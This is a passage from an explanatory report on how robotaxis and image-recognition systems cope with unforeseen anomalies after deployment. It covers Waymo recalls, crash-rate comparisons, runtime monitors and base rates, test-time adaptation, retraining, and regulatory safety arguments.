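Waymo's other November recall, which also covers 4,488 vehicles, followed a crash on 8 May 2026. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* summarises the company's account. An officer directing traffic signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it stopped at the line. Crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The intersection appeared clear, so the car drove into it and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

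TecnoAndroid concludes that the software kept no memory of the signal. This is plausible, but Waymo did not state it as a cause. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, the company began installing a correction in mid-September and finished on 6 November, six months after the crash. Neither article mentions any interim limit on where the cars could drive.

This failure fits neither category well. The software had recognised the officer's signal, and the car had obeyed it. If TecnoAndroid is right, the software then dropped the instruction when the officer disappeared from view. A test that uses single images, such as ImageNet-C, could not reveal this error, because it depends on what happened a few seconds earlier.

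### Which situations were new?

| Situation | Kind of failure | Evidence that the situation was already known |
|---|---|---|
| Chains and gates | Perception or decision | Waymo had identified them as a weakness |
| School buses, first fault | Decision | The software had a feature for buses |
| Floodwater | Mainly decision | The software detected the water |
| Closed ramps in Phoenix | Perception | Road authorities had planned the closures and put up signs |
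| Lane closures in the Bay Area | Perception, decision or both | Waymo had met construction zones in Phoenix a month earlier |
| Closed lanes in the autumn | Unclear | The June recall had dealt with construction zones |
| Hidden police officer | Apparently memory | The car had obeyed the officer's signal |

Most of these were familiar situations that Waymo's system handled badly. None first appeared after Waymo had trained its software, whereas camera damage from car lidars may have first appeared after older vision models were trained. The robotaxi record is therefore weak evidence about unknown types of anomaly, but stronger evidence that a system can fail on a type its developers know about, even after they have tried to correct the failure.

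The traffic break is a better candidate for an unforeseen situation. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, the motoring journalist Hogan recalls being confused by one for the first time after moving to California, but still slowing down and staying behind the police. But drivers who use the state's freeways for long enough will encounter one, so a developer could have included traffic breaks in training. Hogan expects engineers to solve such situations as they arise, but Koopman doubts that this process can make these cars safe.

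Waymo's training may still have lacked an exact combination, such as an officer who disappears behind crossing traffic. The public records do not describe what the training contained, so they cannot establish whether more examples of closed lanes or hidden officers would have prevented these failures.

Waymo made some of the changes itself by releasing new software, extending its service to freeways and expanding into new areas. An operator can test for such changes before making them, unlike changes in the outside world.

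The NHTSA inquiry into Tesla crashes in reduced visibility, described at the start, concerns perception more directly. Poor visibility is also a known type of anomaly in the field, so a finding against Tesla would be further evidence that a known hazard was handled badly.

### Crashes per mile

Recalls and investigations establish that particular failures happen, but they cannot show how often the cars fail per mile, or whether human drivers would do better. For that, Waymo compares its own crash rate $r_W$ with an estimated rate $r_H$ for human drivers:

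$$\text{reduction} = 1 - \frac{r_W}{r_H}.$$

Potter reports that Waymo claims 95 percent fewer serious crashes and 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries. Earlier in 2026, the company said its cars were 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians, across 170 million driverless miles, which is equivalent to a reduction of about 92 percent.

All these figures come from Waymo, and they depend on the choice of human benchmark, which should cover similar roads and count crashes in the same way. Driving conditions also affect the comparison, because Waymo keeps its cars off some flood-prone roads that people may still use. But even if the benchmark had overstated the human injury-crash rate by a factor of two, the claimed 82 percent reduction would still be 64 percent.

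*California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, which found that Waymo's crashes per million miles were falling. Accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles had tripled in 2025, but the company had also put more cars on the road. This is independent evidence of improvement over time, but not of how Waymo compares with human drivers, which the analysis did not examine.

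Deaths are too rare for a precise comparison between robotaxis and human drivers. At the US death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would be involved in about three deaths over the driverless distance that Waymo had recorded by June 2026. Injury crashes are more numerous, but their total doesn't separate crashes caused by driving errors from those that no driver could have avoided. In January 2026, a Waymo car travelling at 17 miles per hour in Santa Monica braked but struck a child, who reported minor injuries. The NTSB opened an investigation, but the crash counts towards the total whatever the investigation finds.

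Robotaxis can have a low overall crash rate and still perform poorly in a rare situation. Suppose human drivers have 100 injury crashes over some distance and robotaxis have 18, a reduction of 82 percent. If 0.1 percent of that distance runs through closed lanes and the human drivers' crashes are spread evenly, they have 0.1 crashes there. If robotaxis had ten times as many injury crashes in closed lanes as human drivers, they would have one crash there, raising their total to about 19. The overall reduction would still be 81 percent, and a regulator who looked only at that figure would miss the danger to people working in the closed lanes.

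## What operators can do after deployment

Operators cannot train a system on a type of anomaly that nobody has seen, but they can limit the harm after deployment. They can run a monitor that triggers a fallback, let the model adjust to new conditions, retrain it on logged failures, or keep it out of places where it is likely to fail. Each measure works for some unknown anomaly types but not others.

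### Runtime monitors and the base-rate problem

A runtime monitor is a program that checks a system's inputs or outputs during operation and triggers a fallback when something looks wrong. In *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), a monitor assesses whether each driving scene resembles the training data. If a scene does not, the car switches from AI perception to a simpler, non-AI method.

Suppose 1 frame in 10,000 shows an anomaly, and the monitor has a recall of 95 percent and a false-positive rate of 5 percent. A million frames then contain 100 anomalies, of which the monitor flags 95. It also flags 5 percent of the 999,900 normal frames, which makes 49,995 false alarms. The chance that an alarm is real is

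$$\frac{95}{95+49{,}995}\approx 0.19\%,$$

or about one in 527. At ten frames a second, a million frames last about 28 hours, so the monitor would raise a false alarm every two seconds. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095 percent.

People who hear "95 percent recall" tend to overlook how rare anomalies are, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) credits Stefan Axelsson with applying the base-rate argument to computer intrusion detection in 2000. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024) warns of the same mistake when structures are inspected from images.

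A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but also misses more anomalies. *Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings* (2026) describes a monitor for vehicle fleets that caught 52.9 percent of anomalies at a false-positive rate of 5 percent and 23.4 percent at a rate of 1 percent. With 1 anomaly in 10,000 inputs, the stricter setting would raise the share of alarms that are real from about 0.11 to 0.23 percent, but it would detect fewer than half as many anomalies.

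An operator could instead wait for three alarms in a row. If errors on successive frames were independent, that would cut false alarms to about 125 per million frames. But a shadow that sets off the monitor in one frame will usually still be there in the next, so the improvement is smaller.

Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, avoided this problem by counting events instead of frames. Their monitor uses the internal signals of a driving program to predict whether its planned path will bring the car within a metre of another road user in the next three seconds. In tests on recorded drives with four driving programs, the monitor caught between 34 and 54 percent of the dangerous episodes with one false alarm every two minutes, and 71 to 84 percent with one every 30 seconds. Xiong and colleagues could not measure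 its performance at a more practical rate, such as one false alarm an hour, because the test recordings lasted only 50 minutes.

The monitor was still useful in a simulator, where braking to a standstill on each alarm cut the collision rate of one driving program from 63.9 to 23.7 percent. This is good evidence that a monitor can prevent crashes without changes to the driving program. However, the scenarios were built to be dangerous, and about half of the samples warranted an alarm. On ordinary roads, the same monitor would stop the car needlessly far more often for each crash it prevented.

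### Recall on types the monitor was not tuned for

The 95 percent in the example comes from tests on known anomaly types. Suppose half of the 100 anomalies are of an unknown type, and the monitor catches only 29 percent of those, as the detector trained on shirts did with boots. It then raises about 62 true alarms instead of 95. The operator would not notice the difference, because missed anomalies do not appear in the alarm log.

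A monitor whose scores separate good predictions from bad ones still needs a suitable threshold, which may depend on the anomaly. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested 24 monitors designed to reject an image classifier's wrong answers. They used nine threats: three sets of unfamiliar objects, three image alterations and three adversarial attacks. For each threat, they chose the threshold in four ways, using ordinary images alone or adding examples of that threat, of the other eight, or of all nine.

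Thresholds worked best when they were chosen using ordinary images and examples of the threat itself. When the threat was unknown, adding examples of the other eight threats did not make up for its absence, and on one of the two main measures the result was worse than with ordinary images alone. In an example that Dang and colleagues examined closely, adding the other eight spread the scores so widely that the threshold was too low for the tested threat with one measure and too high with the other. Thresholds chosen with an earlier measure rejected every image in 116 of 864 experiments.

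Drift can also change a threshold's false-alarm rate when no anomaly is present. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that a single threshold gives different false-alarm rates for different classes, so the overall rate changes with the mix of classes. If a monitor wrongly flags 4 percent of cars and 10 percent of bicycles, its overall false-alarm rate rises from 4.6 percent to 6.4 percent when bicycles go from a tenth of the traffic to four tenths.

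A monitor that recognises unfamiliar images well may still be poor at preventing errors, because a classifier can get an unfamiliar image right and a familiar one wrong. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) found that very good out-of-distribution detection can give a false impression of safety, and recommend judging monitors by how many wrong predictions they catch.

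Some monitors predict what should happen next, so they don't need a list of anomalies. Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)*, monitored a robotic crane with external cameras. Their program estimates properties such as motor strength from the crane's recent movements, predicts its next position, and raises an alarm if either the estimate or the prediction error is unusual. The training simulations varied motor strength between 50 and 150 percent of normal. Some of the real tests went beyond these simulations by slowing the motors to 25 percent, stopping them completely, or striking the load. Over 240 runs, the program classified anomalies 26 percent better than the strongest alternative when it used only cameras.

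That is evidence of detection beyond the training range, but only while the cameras work. Beddow and colleagues excluded runs with a blocked sensor or a load outside the camera's view, to test faults in the crane separately from faults in perception. Two thirds of the runs contained an anomaly, a far higher share than a working crane would produce.

### When the fallback is dangerous

How much harm a false alarm does depends on the fallback. A robot arm that pauses over a table loses a little time, whereas a car that stops in a traffic lane may cause a crash. Santhanam, Mitrevski and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies*, gave robot arms three fallbacks to try in order. The arm first pauses for a few seconds, in case a person is briefly in the way. If the anomaly persists, the arm moves slightly and tries again. If that fails, it returns to a starting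 position from which it is likely to succeed. This sequence raised success rates on two tasks, although the robot sometimes interrupted work it could have finished.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask the company for confirmation before they cross. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the robotaxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests arrived faster than the company could answer them, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Fortune (2025) describes cars that stopped in the middle of intersections and forced other drivers to swerve.

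A dark traffic light was a known type of anomaly, and Waymo's software had a rule for it. The fallback of asking remote staff for help failed because so many cars needed it at once, which a test with one car and one dark signal would not reveal. For example, if remote staff can answer 60 requests a minute and a blackout raises a fleet's requests from 10 a minute to 90, the backlog grows by 30 a minute. After 20 minutes, 600 requests are waiting, and each new one takes ten minutes to reach the front.

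Other parts of the fallback can fail for the same reason. The outage also affected mobile networks. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) points to the danger of hundreds of frozen robotaxis in an earthquake, flood or fire. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

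During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo told its cars to pull over and returned them to depots in waves (Smart Cities Dive, 2025). It then announced a software update for the whole fleet, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). The update may help in the next blackout, but not necessarily in other emergencies. Koopman argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that after a mishandled blackout, regulators should demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. Moon (2026) reports in *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* that the regulator had identified a pattern of such interference and wanted manufacturers to solve it.

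### Test-time adaptation

Unlike a monitor, test-time adaptation updates the model on the unlabelled images it receives, so the model could in principle adjust to an anomaly that nobody foresaw.

The simplest version uses batch-normalization layers, which many image networks contain. Such a layer takes each internal value $z$, subtracts a mean $\mu$ and divides by a standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\hat z = \frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

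In ordinary use, the layer's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ come from the training images. Suppose a value has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 in clear weather, and the edge of a pedestrian raises it to 14. The layer passes on $(14-10)/4 = 1$. Fog reduces contrast, so the mean falls to 6, the standard deviation to 2, and the value at the pedestrian's edge to 8. With the old statistics, the layer passes on $(8-10)/4=-0.5$, as if there were less of an edge than usual. If the system recomputes the statistics from recent foggy images, the layer passes on $(8-6)/2=1$ again.

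Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, tested recomputing batch normalization statistics on ImageNet-C. This raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 39.2 to 50.7 percent and lowered its error relative to AlexNet, an older network, from 76.7 to 62.2 percent, averaged over the 15 corruptions. The network had not trained on the corruptions, and the adaptation used no labels. For a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, relative error fell from 53.6 to 45.4 percent, so adaptation can add to the benefit of robustness training.

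With few images, the new statistics are unreliable. Schneider and colleagues therefore blended the training mean $\mu_s$ with the mean $\mu_t$ of $n$ new images:

$$\bar\mu = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_s + \frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_t,$$

with a similar formula for the variance. The number $N$ determines how much the training statistics count. With $N=16$, even one image lowered the error score to 71.4 percent. Without the blend, the network needed about eight images to do better than it did unadapted, and after 16 to 32 the score was close to its final value.

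The gain disappeared for networks first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images. One such network's score went from 51.7 to 51.6 percent, and a larger one's rose from 45.7 to 47.3 percent. This adaptation may therefore offer less to operators of models trained on web-scale data.

### How adaptation fails over long periods

Other methods also change some of the network's parameters. The widely used method Tent adjusts them to make each prediction more confident. If the network gives a van in fog a 55 percent probability of being a bus and 45 percent of being a van, Tent raises the 55 percent. This usually helps when most predictions are right. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026), Tent raised accuracy on the most severe corruptions in CIFAR-10-C from 56.5 to 81.4 percent. But each update based on a wrong prediction makes the same mistake more likely on the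 next image, and after enough of these updates the network may assign nearly every image to a few classes.

*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) measured this on streams of 7.5 million images. Each image has two corruptions, and over the stream one gradually fades as the other grows, much as fog turns to rain. The streams have three levels of difficulty. The table shows the average accuracy of a ResNet-50.

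| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| New batch-normalization statistics only | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| EATA | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

CoTTA and EATA both include safeguards against collapse, but only EATA's worked here. With a different type of network, EATA also did worse than no adaptation, scoring 38.5 percent compared with 42.0. RDumb adapts in much the same way as EATA but restores the original parameters after every 1,000 batches of 64 images. With this crude reset, it beat every other method in the table. Recomputing only the statistics was also safe, because each batch gets fresh statistics and errors cannot build up.

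Several later methods reset the model only when necessary. *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) resets it when its predictions show signs of drift, which raised accuracy on the medium streams by 2 to 3 points over RDumb. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) reset part of the network when its predictions become unusually concentrated on a few classes. They start with the layers nearest the output, where the damage tends to begin, and so preserve some of what the network has learned.

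Another common safeguard uses two copies of the network. A "student" learns from the predictions of a "teacher", whose parameters are a slowly moving average of the student's:

$$\theta^{\text{teacher}}_n = \beta\,\theta^{\text{teacher}}_{n-1} + (1-\beta)\,\theta^{\text{student}}_n .$$

With the usual $\beta$ of 0.999, the original parameters make up 37 percent of the teacher after 1,000 updates, but only about 0.005 percent after 10,000. By then the teacher is almost entirely an average of the student's past parameters, including any errors they picked up.

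In *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) tested four methods of this kind on long streams, in 40 cases overall. In 21 cases, the adapted network ended up at least one percentage point less accurate than without adaptation. When the teacher kept its original parameters throughout, this happened in three cases.

A fixed teacher also limits how much the student can adapt. On the ImageNet-C corruptions repeated 20 times, CoTTA reached 52.8 percent accuracy with a moving teacher and 35.4 percent with a fixed one. But on one of the streams from Press and colleagues, the fixed teacher did better, with 26.3 percent accuracy against 8.3 percent. An operator without labels cannot tell which kind of stream its system is receiving, so the fixed teacher is the more cautious choice.

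Cameras often deliver one image at a time, which makes adaptation harder still. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (Hwang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) found that recent methods collapsed in up to two thirds of 100 runs on foggy images, while its own method, OriTTA, never collapsed. Before deployment, OriTTA uses the fixed classifier to calculate where the internal features of each class should lie. It later adjusts the network to move clear examples towards those points. It also keeps one image for each class and restores the original network if too many of these images start to receive the same label. OriTTA had the highest average accuracy in all 16 single-image settings.

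Adaptation also takes time. *Tempora* (2026) evaluates nine methods under realistic time limits and finds that their ranking changes across situations. One method did worse than no adaptation in all 240 cases.

These studies support using adaptation to handle lasting changes in image quality, provided that the system can return to its original parameters. But adaptation makes monitoring harder because it changes the network, and a monitor's threshold and safety test results measured before the change may not apply afterward.

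### Why a single rare event gives nothing to adapt to

A sandstorm affects thousands of images in much the same way, so the statistics of the first few help with the rest. An invented road sign such as the purple triangle occupies a small part of an otherwise normal scene and barely changes those statistics. Even if the sign changed them more, a blend with $N=16$ would move only a seventeenth of the way to the new values after one image.

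More images of the same sign would not be enough either. If a car approaches the sign for two seconds, its camera may record 20 frames, but none of them shows whether the lane is open or closed, so no method that uses only unlabelled images can learn which it is. Tent would make the network more confident in its current prediction, whatever that is.

Schneider and colleagues' success with a single image is consistent with this. Blur or noise affects the whole picture without changing the correct label, so one image contains many examples of the damage. Test-time adaptation can therefore help with an unknown type of corruption that persists, but it cannot identify an unknown object or determine the right response to an unfamiliar situation.

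### Retraining on logged failures

Retraining can supply that meaning, because people label the new examples. *Connected Dependability Cage* describes a cycle in which scenes flagged by the monitor are added to the training data and so become known. Retraining comes too late for the first victims of a new anomaly, and the delay can be long. Waymo took six months to finish correcting the fault behind the crash with the hidden police officer, and in breast screening the correct label may take three years to arrive.

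Finding the useful examples takes a long time when most alarms are false. In the base-rate example, 28 hours of driving produced 50,090 alarms. If a person needs ten seconds to check each one, the review takes 139 hours, or about five hours for every hour of driving. The operator can group similar alarms and check a sample from each group, but this may miss an anomaly that happened only once.

The log is also a biased sample of anomalies. If a monitor catches 95 percent of one anomaly type and 29 percent of another, and both are equally common, the log will have more than three times as many entries for the first. Retraining on the log then helps most with the type the monitor already catches more often. Randomly checking inputs that raised no alarm can correct this bias, but finding a rare type this way requires checking many images.

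A network that trains only on new failures may get worse at images it used to handle correctly, because training changes parameters it also uses for those images. Developers usually mix old images with the new ones to prevent this, but some losses may not show up in the average score. Suppose a network gets 9,500 of 10,000 test images right before an update and 9,600 after it. It may have corrected 100 errors and made no new ones, or corrected 300 and made 200 new ones. Sójka and colleagues count these new errors, which they call negative flips, to measure the damage from test-time adaptation. Developers can do the same after retraining.

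Each new version therefore needs its own tests. By the rule of three, showing that the error rate on one anomaly type is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 random examples without an error. Testing 50 types this way takes 150,000 examples per update. Developers can reuse old test images, but they risk overfitting to them. A change to one part of a system can also create faults in another, as happened with the update that made Waymo's cars set off too early beside school buses.

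### Limits on where and when the system runs

Operators can also restrict the conditions in which a system works, which in driving are called its operational design domain. A robotaxi company may exclude freeways or heavy rain, and a hospital may limit a screening system to the makes of scanner on which the hospital has tested it.

Suppose an operator's cars meet an unknown anomaly type once per 10,000 miles on city streets and once per 2,000 miles on freeways, and drive equally far on both. Keeping the cars off freeways would cut these encounters by two thirds, from 3 to 1 per 10,000 miles. The operator would lose half of its service, or trips would be slower if the cars took city streets instead. The operator has to estimate the two rates from past anomalies, so the benefit could be smaller.

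A limit on operating in heavy rain works only if the system can detect when the rain is too heavy. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), which tests a monitor for a car's perception software, assumes that a separate monitor detects when the car leaves its permitted conditions. It also notes that needless interventions make the system less available. Anomalies can also arise well within the permitted conditions, as when the San Francisco blackout affected ordinary streets where Waymo had permission to drive.

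Operators can limit a vehicle's speed to reduce the harm from any obstacle, including anomalies that nobody has thought of and no rule can exclude. A car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 27 metres to stop from 40 miles per hour and 7 metres from 20, not counting its reaction time. If it hits something without braking, it has a quarter as much kinetic energy at 20 miles per hour as at 40. Lower speeds therefore protect people from unfamiliar obstacles as well as familiar ones, as long as slow traffic does not create dangers of its own.

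### How official rules treat the unknown

ISO 21448:2022 acknowledges that some hazardous scenarios will remain unknown when a vehicle goes on sale. It therefore calls for a process to monitor vehicles in the field, so that the manufacturer can assess newly discovered hazards and respond. The standard is voluntary, so its legal force depends on regulators and contracts that refer to it.

A significant change to an approved medical device normally needs a new review. Since December 2022, US law has let manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes they intend to make, how they will develop and test them, and what risks the changes carry. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, they can make those changes without a new submission. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

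Such a plan could cover retraining on images from new scanner models and set a minimum sensitivity that each version must reach. This shortens the response to foreseeable drift but helps less with failures that nobody foresaw, because a remedy outside the plan may still need its own review.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime and to report serious incidents, in most cases within 15 days of learning of them. Changes that the provider fixed in advance and documented in the original assessment do not count as substantial modifications, which resembles the American approach. The duties for many high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to 16 months. Cars are largely exempt from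 these duties because separate vehicle legislation covers them.

All three sets of rules rely on the manufacturer to discover new hazards. Monitoring reveals only the failures that someone notices, so a manufacturer could comply for years while its detector misses a new type of anomaly without anyone knowing.

### What an operator can claim in a safety argument

A safety argument is a structured case that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. The table lists claims an operator might make and, where the rule of three applies, the minimum evidence needed for 95 percent confidence.

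| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The system errs on at most 0.1 percent of images of a named anomaly type | About 3,000 random images of that type from actual use, with no errors by the current version |
| The monitor catches at least 95 percent of named types | About 60 random real anomalies of those types, all caught at a threshold chosen beforehand |
| The monitor raises at most one false alarm an hour | At least three hours of representative use without a false alarm, and more if any occurs |
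| The fallback is safe | Tests in which many vehicles need it at once and lose contact with remote staff |
| Adaptation does no harm | Labelled samples from streams as long as those in use, compared with the unadapted model |
| An update corrected a fault | Failures per encounter before and after, and a count of new errors on older tests |
| Unknown types make up at most a given share of anomalies | A recent log sorted into types, an estimate with its margin of error, and a yearly count of new types |

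The evidence for one row does not carry over to another. For instance, a monitor's recall on named anomaly types cannot support a claim about unknown ones. Evidence also becomes outdated, because a software update can invalidate the test results and drift can change the inputs.

No finite set of tests can show that a system will withstand every future anomaly, but an operator can argue for a limit on the harm. Suppose the operator estimates from its log that a car meets an unknown type of anomaly at most once per 100,000 miles. Without evidence of how many of these anomalies the monitor detects, the operator has to assume that it misses them all. If at most one encounter in 100 causes a serious injury at the permitted speed, unknown types cause at most one serious injury per 10 million miles on average.

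The monitor catches 95 percent of known anomalies, but nobody has measured its recall on new ones, so it would be a mistake to multiply this estimate by 5 percent and promise one injury per 200 million miles. The other two figures also need support. The rate of encounters comes from past logs, so the operator has to keep checking it. The operator can estimate the injury rate from crashes at similar speeds, whatever their cause, but a new anomaly could lead to a different kind of accident, such as a slow car driving into deep water.
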